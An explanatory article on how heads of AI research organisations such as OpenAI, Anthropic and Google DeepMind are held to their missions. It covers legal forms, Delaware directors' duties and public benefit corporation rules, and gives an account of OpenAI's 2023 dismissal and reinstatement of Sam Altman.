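# How the heads of AI research organisations are held to their mission and to outside oversight

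## Who heads an AI research organisation and whom they answer to

An AI research organisation is a company, charity or public institute that builds new artificial intelligence systems or does the science behind them. A few do frontier research, which means training the most capable general-purpose models. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which is part of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Meta, the owner of Facebook, has its own AI division, and xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, now belongs to his rocket company, SpaceX. Governments also fund institutes, such as the United Kingdom's Alan Turing Institute in London, which covers data science and AI.

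The head of an AI research organisation is the person who runs it day to day, usually its chief executive or director. Sam Altman heads OpenAI, Dario Amodei heads Anthropic and Demis Hassabis heads Google DeepMind. An organisation's mission is its stated purpose, which may appear in its legal founding documents or only in public statements. AI laboratories tend to have very broad missions, and all three of these have promised to benefit humanity.

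Accountability means having to explain one's decisions to someone who can judge them and impose consequences. A chief executive who gives a long interview is explaining himself, but this is publicity rather than accountability because the interviewer cannot dismiss him. Any claim that a head is accountable therefore needs to specify to whom, for what, and with what consequence. At an ordinary firm, the chief executive answers to the board for the company's performance and may lose the job. These details are harder to specify for a head who is "accountable to humanity", because humanity as a whole does not meet to judge executives or dismiss them.

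### The legal forms

An organisation's legal form settles, at least by default, who sits above the head.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. A nonprofit corporation can earn money, but it has no owners and must put any surplus back into its purpose. This protects its head from investors who want a return, but it also removes two of the usual checks on a board. As the law professors McDonnell and Rozenshtein point out in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (2024), there are no shareholders to vote the directors out or sue them. The sitting directors typically choose their own successors. McDonnell and Rozenshtein warn that this may be a severe accountability problem. Such a board may be loyal to the mission, but if it is lazy or mistaken, outsiders have few ways to correct it.

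An ordinary company belongs to its shareholders. Under American corporate law, especially in Delaware, where most large US companies incorporate, directors are normally expected to maximise shareholders' financial return, even when safety and profit conflict. In practice, courts give directors considerable discretion under the business judgment rule, and a board that wants to spend heavily on safety can usually find a business reason for it. McDonnell and Rozenshtein worry that the other pressures on managers mostly push toward profit.

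The public benefit corporation, or PBC, lies between these two. It is a for-profit company whose directors must balance investors' financial interests, the interests of the people the company affects, and a public benefit named in its founding certificate. Anthropic is a PBC, and so is the company through which OpenAI now does its business. McDonnell and Rozenshtein see little value in the form on its own, because a company can use the public benefit as a pretext while pursuing profit, and the law does little to stop it. They are more hopeful about arrangements that change who picks the directors. Both companies have such an arrangement. A trust elects most of Anthropic's board, and a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of OpenAI's.

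Some laboratories, such as Google DeepMind and Meta's AI group, are divisions of publicly traded companies rather than independent organisations. The head of such a division reports to a more senior executive. The parent company's directors owe their duties to that company and its shareholders, whatever purpose the division has announced.

The publicly funded institute differs from the others because no one invests in it for profit. The Alan Turing Institute is a registered charity and a company limited by guarantee, a British type of company with members instead of shareholders. Its founding members were five universities and a government research council, according to MACC Hub's *The Alan Turing Institute*. Each nominates one trustee, and the remaining trustees are independent (University of Edinburgh, 2024). The funder has most of the practical leverage. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI),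 the state's research funding agency, agreed in 2024 to give the institute £100 million over five years, as Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory'* reported, and has since reviewed the institute's value for money.

### What boards, shareholders and attorneys general do

A board of directors is the small group with final legal authority over a corporation. It appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and it approves the biggest decisions, but the executives run the corporation day to day. In a British charity the directors are also trustees, who control the charity's work on behalf of the people it exists to help.

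A shareholder owns part of a company, gains when it grows, and can usually vote for its directors. Shareholders influence a chief executive by choosing the board, selling their shares, and occasionally going to court, but rarely by giving orders.

At AI companies, voting power often doesn't match economic ownership. Anthropic's founders hold a special share that has no economic rights but carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares to the public. The OpenAI Foundation likewise has far more control than its shares alone would give it, because it came out of OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring with 26% of the equity and the sole right to appoint the directors. Fortune (2026) wrote that the Foundation "ceded 74% control" in the restructuring, which is accurate only for the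 shares.

A state attorney general is the chief legal officer of a US state, whose job includes supervising charities. In California, the office has primary responsibility for ensuring that charities keep to their founding documents and for protecting their assets, according to the preamble of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI. Its authority extends to nonprofits from other states that operate in California. An attorney general thus provides some of the oversight that shareholders provide at a company, which is why OpenAI spent nearly a year in talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware before it could restructure.

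### The stated missions

OpenAI's mission is to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, roughly means AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people do. The nonprofit's founding certificate includes this phrase and a statement that the organisation does not exist for "the private gain of any person". Opponents of the restructuring stressed this in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*. Under the 2025 memorandum, the company has the same mission as the nonprofit, and the company's certificate includes it.

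OpenAI has also published a charter, a page of principles that says "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act in someone else's interests, or for a purpose, rather than in one's own interests. The charter uses the legal term but is not a founding document. OpenAI has promised California that the company will publish it, but the duties that a court could enforce come from the certificates and from Delaware law.

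Critics often complain about changes to OpenAI's stated mission. Fortune found that OpenAI changed its description of its mission six times in nine annual tax filings, and that the 2025 form no longer mentioned safety. These changes are decent evidence of how OpenAI's leaders wished to describe the organisation, but they did not change its legal purpose, because a tax return does not amend a certificate of incorporation.

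Anthropic's mission is also a legal one. Its certificate commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". The wording has changed once, according to the programmer Simon Willison, who read copies of the certificates that a researcher had obtained from the State of Delaware. The 2021 original referred to "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" (Willison, 2026). So a company can rewrite a legal mission too, but it has to file an amendment, and anyone can ask Delaware for a copy.

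Google DeepMind's mission is to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". That sentence comes from the laboratory's "About" page, according to Lévesque (2026), whose *Public Good or Private Gain?* compares the three companies for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. Alphabet is a traditional for-profit corporation whose directors are not bound by the web page, and Google could quickly change the mission by editing it.

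Writing a mission into a certificate of incorporation gives certain people the standing to complain about a breach and a place to do it, but it does not define a breach. "Benefit humanity" comes with no test that a laboratory could clearly fail, so the laboratory's head can defend nearly any product launch as a benefit to humanity, sometimes sincerely.

### Who appoints the head and who can remove them

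In a Delaware corporation, the board normally hires and fires the chief executive, so the chief executive's accountability depends largely on who chooses the board. The table shows the formal arrangements in late 2026.

| Organisation | Legal form | Who appoints the head | Who can remove the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit's control | The company's board, whose members the OpenAI Foundation appoints | The company's board; the Foundation can replace its members at any time |
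| Anthropic | Listed public benefit corporation | The board: a trust elects four of seven directors, and the founders control the vote on the other three | The board; the trust can also replace its four directors |
| Google DeepMind | Division of a listed company, Alphabet | Alphabet's management | Alphabet's management, under Alphabet's board |
| Meta (AI division) | Division of a listed company | Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg, who also controls most shareholder votes |
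| xAI | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary company | SpaceX's board; Musk's shares elect a majority of it | Holders of SpaceX's Class B shares, in effect Musk |
| Alan Turing Institute | Charity and company limited by guarantee | The board of trustees | The board of trustees |

The bodies that guard the mission at OpenAI and Anthropic have indirect power over the chief executive. If the OpenAI Foundation wanted to remove Altman and the company's board did not, the Foundation would have to replace directors and wait for the new ones to act. Such a conflict seems unlikely at present because the two boards have nearly the same members. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical website from October 2026, counts eleven Foundation directors, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. Altman sits on both boards, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

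The figures for Anthropic come from *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), published the day the company's shares began trading. Amodei is a director as well as chief executive. If the board decides by simple majority, the four directors whom the trust elects could dismiss him without any votes from the founders' side. Outside investors could not dismiss him, because they would hold less than half the votes however many ordinary shares they bought.

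Musk's position is the most secure of the six. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. The business became SpaceXAI in July, according to Moon's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026), and in October Musk announced another new name, SpaceXSI. He is chief executive and chairman of SpaceX. Under the company's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), holders of its Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, elect a majority of the board, and Musk owns enough of those shares to control the outcome. Only a vote of the Class B holders can remove him from his posts, according to a Reuters report relayed in Gujarat Samachar's *SpaceX IPO filing says only Elon Musk can remove Elon Musk* (2026). He therefore answers only to himself inside the company, though regulators and courts can still act against him.

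By contrast, Hassabis at Google DeepMind and Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, each have a superior who can replace them without consulting anyone charged with protecting a mission.

Formal power also doesn't fully explain whom a head answers to. OpenAI's board used its power to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days. At the Turing Institute, pressure came from outside the board. Jean Innes resigned as chief executive in September 2025 while the government was pressing the institute to change (Civil Society, *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure*, 2025). The trustees then looked for a successor, and George Williamson took over in 2026. Ministers are not listed in the institute's row of the table, but they belong in an account of whom its head answers to.

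### Why money and mission pull apart

OpenAI tried to put its mission first by staying a nonprofit, with no investors to please. It hoped donations would pay for its research, but they fell short, so in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investment. Microsoft alone later invested $13.8 billion, according to Fortune, and held about 27% of the company after the 2025 restructuring.

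Training frontier models takes enormous amounts of computing, and the cost has kept growing. Anthropic raised $13 billion in a single funding round in September 2025, roughly a hundred times what UKRI promised the Turing Institute for five years. In the first nine months of 2026 Anthropic took in $33.2 billion and still made an operating loss of $1.26 billion, according to company filings that Lévesque cites. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) reported that xAI's parent company was carrying billions of dollars of debt when SpaceX took it over. Investors have offered money on a scale that no donor has, and they expect a profit. A head who takes their money therefore has obligations to them as well as to the mission.

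OpenAI's leaders have argued that the two obligations support each other. While planning the restructuring, OpenAI (2024) wrote that a successful company would leave the nonprofit well funded and better able to pursue the mission. This argument has some merit, since the Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion when the restructuring closed, far more than OpenAI ever raised in gifts. But a stake of that size also gives the Foundation, which is supposed to say no when growth and the mission conflict, a strong financial reason to want the company to grow.

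Lévesque concludes that the leading companies all end up following the market, whatever their legal structure, and resolve any tension in favour of financial interest. That conclusion may be too broad, since there is some evidence that structure can matter. In parts of Europe, especially Denmark, nonprofit foundations own and run commercial firms. McDonnell and Rozenshtein report that these firms generally do as well financially as comparable companies, often with somewhat less risk. The evidence on their social record is thinner, but it suggests that they do at least as well there too. A nonprofit can therefore own a business without ruining it or abandoning its own purpose.

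A further problem is that AI laboratories are racing one another. If a careful laboratory slows down and its rivals do not, the danger to everyone else may hardly change, and the careful one may lose engineers and investors to the others. Its head can then reasonably argue that raising more money and moving faster serves the mission. That may well be correct in a given case, but a head who had put money first all along would make the same argument, so the directors have to decide which situation they are in.

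## The legal duties of directors and executives

Directors choosing between caution and growth must follow the law of the state where their company is incorporated. OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated in Delaware, where judges in a specialist business court, the Court of Chancery, decide cases without juries. Delaware law sets high standards for directors, but shareholders rarely win damages when directors fall short of them.

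In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, the judge, Cook (2026), distinguished the standard of conduct, which is what the law expects directors to do, from the standard of review, which is the test a judge applies when someone sues them. The standard of review is usually more forgiving, so a director can do worse than the law expects and still win in court.

### Care, loyalty and the business judgment rule

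Directors owe two basic duties. The duty of care requires them to take reasonable care over their decisions, which includes gathering the important information reasonably available. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith and to put the corporation and its shareholders ahead of themselves. Approving a merger without reading the papers may breach the duty of care, and steering a contract to one's own firm may breach the duty of loyalty. Executives owe the same duties as directors, according to *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (Laster, 2023), so a chief executive owes them with or without a board seat.

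In an ordinary company, these duties serve the shareholders. Cook, drawing on earlier decisions, described the directors' task as maximising the company's long-term value for the shareholders' benefit. Directors may look after customers, employees or the public only as a means to that end, though in practice the focus on the long term gives them wide discretion.

Under the business judgment rule, the default standard of review, a judge presumes that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no personal stake in the outcome. To overcome that presumption by alleging carelessness, a shareholder must show gross negligence, which in Delaware means something close to recklessness. Under Laster's ruling, this is harder to prove than criminal negligence.

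A decision to release or delay an AI model would normally fall under the business judgment rule, but judges examine some decisions more closely. When directors sell control of a company, a judge may apply enhanced scrutiny and ask whether they acted reasonably. When the people making a decision stand to gain from it personally, the judge may apply the strictest test, entire fairness, and examine both the price and the process.

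Delaware also lets a company put a clause in its certificate of incorporation that frees directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care. Under such a clause, shareholders can't recover damages from directors even for gross negligence. They have to prove disloyalty or bad faith.

### The duty of oversight

Boards can also do harm without making a decision. Directors may not learn that employees are breaking the law, or that a product has become dangerous, until people are hurt. The duty of oversight deals with this problem, so it is probably the part of company law most relevant to AI safety.

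Lawyers call a suit of this kind a Caremark claim, after a 1996 Court of Chancery decision about a health-care company. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the Caremark standard ten years later in Stone v. Ritter, as Law360's *Delaware Supreme Court Adopts "Caremark" Standard In Assessing Director Oversight Liability* (2006) reported. That case concerned AmSouth, a bank that paid $50 million in fines and penalties because employees had not reported suspicious transactions to the authorities. The violations occurred because an employee did not follow the bank's existing policies, according to Quimbee's *Stone v. Ritter*. The directors won because they had set up a system, and its failure did not show bad faith on their part.

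According to the American Agricultural Law Association's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*, a shareholder can hold directors liable by showing either that they "utterly failed" to set up any reporting system or controls, or that they had a system and consciously failed to monitor it. Both amount to bad faith, which breaches the duty of loyalty, so a clause that excuses careless directors does not protect them from this liability.

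The facts of *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a 2019 Delaware Supreme Court case, are closer to the situation of an AI laboratory. The American ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries had a listeria outbreak in early 2015. Three people died, and the company recalled all its products, shut all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workforce, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court's Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*. A shareholder sued the directors for failing to oversee food safety.

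Blue Bell argued that it nominally complied with federal food regulations. The court found that this did not show that the board had any system for monitoring safety, as the law firm Gibson Dunn (2019) explained. Blue Bell sold a single product, whose safety was "mission critical", so the directors needed a way to hear about safety themselves and could not just leave it to managers. The ruling let the shareholder gather evidence for his claim but did not hold the directors liable. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) noted that oversight was still "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win a judgment.

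A frontier laboratory also depends on a small number of products, and a court could well treat the safety of its models as mission critical. Regular reports to the board on dangerous capabilities would then be a legal duty as well as good practice. It's uncertain whether a court would treat laboratories like food makers, which work under detailed safety law, because oversight claims usually involve some breach of law. The claims that survive also tend to follow a disaster. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2024 Caremark Developments* cites the case of the drug distributor AmerisourceBergen, in which the Delaware Supreme Court revived claims over the company's role in the opioid crisis.

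The duty of oversight also depends little on how cautious a board is. Directors who hear their safety team's warnings, discuss them seriously and then release the model anyway have probably met it.

Before 2023 it was unsettled whether executives owed this duty too. Shareholders of McDonald's had sued David Fairhurst, its former head of human resources, for ignoring sexual harassment at the company and allegedly taking part in it. Fairhurst argued that Delaware law recognised no oversight claims against officers, but Laster disagreed, according to the law firm Duane Morris. An officer must make a good-faith effort to set up information systems in his own area, and must either deal with warning signs or report them upward. He also can't ignore credible evidence of law-breaking because it falls in another department. Most officers have a limited area, but Laster thought a chief executive's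 would probably cover the whole company (quoted by the Compliance Podcast Network).

The court still dismissed the claims against the directors and officers just over a month later, according to Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023). Oversight suits are derivative, meaning that a shareholder sues on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. Because the board normally decides whether the company sues anyone, the shareholder must first ask it to act or show that asking would be futile. The McDonald's shareholders could not show that asking would be futile. So if the head of a laboratory hides safety warnings from the board, that same board normally still decides first whether the company should sue.

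### Directors of a nonprofit

Nonprofit directors also owe care and loyalty, but their loyalty is to the organisation's charitable purpose. For OpenAI's nonprofit, that purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (Frazier, 2025), by a law scholar, describes this purpose as effectively a contract with California and Delaware, which gave the organisation the advantages of nonprofit status in return. Courts in both states can also consider outside evidence of what a purpose means. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it did not need to be the first to build AGI, and an opponent could use that statement against a board that justified every risk by the need to be first.

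Latsonas (2026) points out in *The Punctilio of Humanity* that donors and intended beneficiaries generally can't sue to make a charity use its money as they expected. Enforcement falls mainly to state attorneys general. Frazier doubts that they still have the resources or the political will to hold large companies to account, though the attorneys general of California and Delaware did win concessions from OpenAI over its restructuring.

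Private parties sometimes try to enforce these duties in court. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the organisation, accusing it of abandoning its nonprofit commitments, but a jury ruled against him on May 18, 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

### The balancing duty of a public benefit corporation

Delaware has allowed public benefit corporations since 2013. The law firm Weil counts nearly two dozen that are publicly traded or plan to be soon. They include the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, and those already publicly traded were all much smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*).

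The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a company to name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation (section 362). The board must balance that benefit with the interests of shareholders and of the people whom the company materially affects, but the law does not specify how much weight each should get (section 365). Morris Nichols (2020), a Delaware law firm, stressed that the named benefit has no priority over the other interests. An AI company's directors might therefore have to balance investors' returns against the interests of users, of workers whom its products displace and, arguably, of everyone alive.

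Directors have strong protection when they balance these interests. They owe no duty to members of the public who have an interest in the benefit, or to people whom the company's conduct affects. A legal safe harbour also treats directors as having met their duties to shareholders and the company if their decision was informed and disinterested, and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares in the company does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest. Unless the certificate provides otherwise, a failure to balance the interests does not count as bad faith when there is no conflict of interest, so a clause excusing directors from damages will usually cover that failure.

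Under Section 367, shareholders can sue to enforce the balance only if they hold, individually or together, at least 2% of the shares. At a listed company, the minimum is 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. If a listed company were valued at $1.75 trillion, 2% would be $35 billion, so the $2 million minimum would apply. That is about 0.0001% of the company, within reach of a rich individual or a modest fund.

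An unlisted company has no such alternative to the 2% threshold. The value of the OpenAI Foundation's stake at the 2025 restructuring implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion, so 2% was about $10 billion. Going public therefore makes a public benefit corporation far easier to sue.

Latsonas suggests that Delaware's attorney general could also sue OpenAI's public benefit corporation over its mission, but this is doubtful if the suit is about how directors balance competing interests. Section 367 now applies the ownership threshold to any action to enforce that balancing duty, with no exception for public officials. An older version, preserved in Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019), covered only derivative suits. An attorney general has much stronger authority over the nonprofit that controls the company, and over the promises OpenAI made in order to restructure.

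Shareholders are also the only people entitled to the company's report on its mission. At least every two years, a public benefit corporation must give them a statement of its objectives, how it measures progress towards them and how well it has done. The board chooses the objectives and the measures. The company need not publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its certificate of incorporation or bylaws require this.

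Cook's July 2026 decision was the first to apply these rules to a sale of control. MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students, urgently needed cash in early 2025 to satisfy its lenders. Two investment funds that already owned about a quarter of its shares offered $20 million. In return, they could convert nearly $109 million of debt into shares at $2.25 each, which would raise their combined stake to about 85%. The share price in the previous funding round was $15.50. Three independent directors hired their own lawyers and financial adviser and approved the deal. Shareholders with more than half the stock had asked for a vote but did not get one, and a group with nearly 30% sued.

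Directors of an ordinary company who sell control must seek the best price reasonably available. Cook held that this duty does not bind directors of a public benefit corporation, since they have to weigh the price against other interests. He left open whether a judge should check that the balance they strike is reasonable, because the shareholders' case failed under the safe harbour anyway. The shareholders had conceded that the three directors were independent, and complained only that the directors should have looked harder for a better offer, which concerned just one of the three interests the directors had to balance. The shareholders later argued that there was no record of any balancing. Cook answered that they had to allege facts to support this, and could have asked to inspect the company's records before suing.

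The dispute was about money, and Cook decided it on the complaint, before either side had gathered evidence. A judge might be less lenient with a board that had plainly ignored its mission. Still, the directors won without having to show that they had considered the public benefit.

### Does the form bind leaders to the mission?

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that the public benefit form was consistent with its commitment to AI safety. Supporters of such companies sometimes make the stronger claim that the form obliges their leaders to put the mission first.

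Critics think the public benefit form permits much more than it requires. Directors may give up profit for the mission, but they may also give the mission very little weight, and it would be hard for anyone to prove that they had got the balance wrong. McDonnell and Rozenshtein predicted in 2024 that public benefit status would be a "fig leaf" for OpenAI if it gave up its nonprofit form. Even at the clothing company Patagonia, among the most admired public benefit corporations, there are similar worries. Greg Curtis, who runs the nonprofit that owns shares in Patagonia, told Latsonas that the form can slip into greenwashing and that boards have too much freedom in running the business and in reporting on themselves.

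The critics' best evidence comes from OpenAI's own history. When OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, the operating agreement stated that the company's duty to the mission would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". An ordinary public benefit corporation has no such ranking. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, told Frazier in May 2025 that OpenAI would lose a legally enforceable obligation to put the public's interest above profit if it adopted this form. The final restructuring partly met his objection by adding a special rule, absent from the standard form, that puts the mission first in safety and security decisions.

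Defenders of the public benefit corporation reply that permission to consider the public benefit is valuable. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Ortutay the example of Musk's takeover of Twitter in 2022. In his view, Twitter's directors would have had to sell even if they had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate, because he had offered far more than their advisers thought the company was worth. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have taken such doubts into account. *From Algorithms to Altruism*, an analysis of AI start-ups by the law firm Farrell Fritz, adds that the form may deter activist investors, since any directors they elected would still have to consider the public benefit.

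Defenders of the public benefit corporation are right that it helps directors resist takeovers, and Cook's decision supports them. But the business judgment rule already gives directors of ordinary companies most of the freedom they need for everyday decisions about safety, so the form adds the most protection when someone is trying to buy the company. At Anthropic, the founders control the general shareholder vote, so a hostile bid would fail anyway. The form therefore does little to bind leaders to the mission, though it protects those who already want to put the mission first.

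### A three-month delay

Suppose a chief executive holds back a finished model for three months because its safety test results worry her, and the delay costs $400 million. She takes the decision to the board. The directors, who have nothing to gain personally, read the test results and agree.

In an ordinary company, any shareholder could bring a derivative suit over the lost money but would almost certainly lose. She and the directors informed themselves, and they can point to the lawsuits and lost customers that a bad release might have caused. A judge applying the business judgment rule wouldn't ask whether $400 million was too high a price for avoiding those risks. She would be in real legal danger only if she declared that she was acting for humanity and didn't care whether shareholders ever benefited, and her lawyers would presumably persuade her not to say that.

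If she had released the model on time instead, the shareholders would have little to complain about unless something went badly wrong. They could then bring an oversight claim for the company's losses. The claim might survive if the board had no way of hearing about safety, or if she had hidden the test results, but it would probably fail if the directors had seen the results and gone ahead with the release. People injured by the model could not sue her for breach of fiduciary duty, because she owed them none, though they might have claims under other laws.

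At a public benefit corporation, investors who challenged the delay as a failure to balance competing interests would need enough shares to sue. Their case would be even weaker, because the board must weigh safety against profit. The protection in section 365 mentions only directors, so a chief executive has an extra reason to get the board's approval.

However, shareholders who care about the mission could challenge the release on mission grounds, which they could not do at an ordinary company. Owning $2 million of stock in a listed company would allow them to sue, but they would probably lose. If the board's minutes recorded even one serious safety briefing, it would be hard to argue that the directors were uninformed. Even without such a record, Cook's reasoning suggests that a complaint about only one of the three interests may not be enough.

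Damages would not help these shareholders either, because the company made money from the release. They would need a court order quickly to stop it. MPower's shareholders asked the court to speed up their case, but the judge refused. By the time he heard the motion to dismiss, eight months later, they had given up on an injunction. With a similar delay, an AI model would be released long before the hearing.

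A nonprofit that owned the model outright would have no shareholders to sue over the $400 million. An attorney general could in theory challenge the delay, but would have to argue that caution had violated the charity's purpose, and it's hard to imagine that argument succeeding. The release would be easier to challenge, because a nonprofit's directors can't defend it by pointing to investors' returns. They would argue instead that the revenue pays for the mission and that a useful model benefits humanity. If their emails showed that they thought the model dangerous and wanted the money anyway, the attorney general might well win. With weaker evidence, the attorney general would more likely negotiate a set of promises from the nonprofit.

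The delay is legally safe in all three forms, and the release usually is too. The chief executive could still lose her job, since a board unhappy about losing $400 million can dismiss her without accusing her of breaching any duty.

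## The power to dismiss the head: OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, without accusing him of breaking any law. Four days later they agreed to take him back, and most of them then left the board. No other board with a duty to a mission has fired the head of a frontier laboratory, so these events are the only full test of such a board's power.

### The board in 2023

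At the time, a nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., controlled the company that built and sold the models. Outsiders could invest in the company for capped returns, but its operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit. Investors had no say in who sat on the nonprofit's board. Even Microsoft, which invested $10 billion in 2023 according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), had no seat. The independent directors held no equity, as OpenAI (2023) stressed when announcing the dismissal, so they would not personally lose money if the company's value fell.

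The board had six members. Altman ran the company with Greg Brockman, who was its president and the board's chairman. Ilya Sutskever was the company's chief scientist. The other three came from outside: Adam D'Angelo, who heads the question-and-answer website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

Under the bylaws, a majority of the board could remove a director in writing, without notice or a formal meeting. A majority was four of the six directors, so everyone except Altman and Brockman had to agree. This had become possible when three other directors left earlier that year. Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a record of his sworn questioning in October 2025. He was waiting for a board whose majority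 was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

### From the dismissal to the return

On November 16, the four directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) uses trial exhibits to reconstruct much of what followed.

Sutskever told Altman he was being dismissed on a video call the next day. Altman asked how he could help, according to Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, as retold by the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 in *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026). The directors then announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which they said had hindered their work, but they gave no examples. They also removed Brockman from the board but expected him to stay on as an executive. He quit the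 same day, and three others also left, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

Over the weekend the directors talked with Altman's side about his return and also looked for alternatives. Sutskever remembered a call, probably on Saturday, in which Anthropic's leaders discussed merging with OpenAI and taking over its leadership. He was "very unhappy" about the idea, but he recalled that the other directors were a lot more supportive. Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended almost at once.

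On Sunday the directors publicly stood by their decision. Murati was by then trying to bring Altman back, so they replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. When Altman asked Murati how things were going, she answered "Directionally very bad" in one of the 78 text messages the two exchanged that night.

On Monday, November 20, Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI group, as Good Morning America reported. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also offered to hire every OpenAI employee. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever also signed, three days after he had told Altman he was fired.

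The board agreed on Tuesday to rehire Altman and Brockman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, became chairman, and the economist Larry Summers joined the board. As concessions to the old directors, Altman accepted an outside investigation and did not immediately get his board seat back.

### The outside review

A special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale on December 8. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI released a summary of the findings but not the report itself, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024).

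According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale found that the directors had lost trust in Altman, had described their reasons accurately in public, and had acted within their broad discretion. It also found that they had acted hastily, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns. They had expected his removal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. Taylor told reporters that the directors had acted in good faith.

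WilmerHale also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". This is a weak defence of him, because a board may dismiss a chief executive simply because it no longer trusts him. OpenAI published no findings on whether particular complaints about Altman were true. The new board expressed full confidence in him and returned him to his seat on the board.

The committee belonged to a board formed under the deal to reinstate Altman, which is a reason for some caution about the review. But Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers.

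### What the trial added

The main participants gave fuller accounts of the dismissal under oath in Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit over OpenAI's nonprofit commitments. The jury found that Musk had sued too late (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026), so the verdict did not settle any questions about the dismissal.

Sutskever had written a 52-page memo at the outside directors' request. In it he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another, and he thought the right response was "termination". He sent the memo only to the outside directors, by disappearing email, because he worried it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

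Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that Toner described a pattern of behaviour with no single cause, involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. She had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported that this didn't surprise her, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could believe what Altman told them.

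Murati had played a much larger part than her public support for Altman suggested. Most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from her. She testified that Altman told different people opposite things and was sometimes deceptive with her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

Altman rejected this account. He spoke of "misunderstandings" and said "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

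### How far safety was a reason

Accounts still conflict over whether safety concerns contributed to the dismissal. WilmerHale found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Murati called her own concerns "completely management related".

Sutskever, by contrast, told the court that Altman's behaviour did not help with "any grand goal", including building AGI safely, according to the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd. McCauley said the directors had come to doubt their oversight of the company when the stakes for AI safety were about to get much higher. In a text to Altman that Sunday night, Murati said the directors did not want his "hand on agi".

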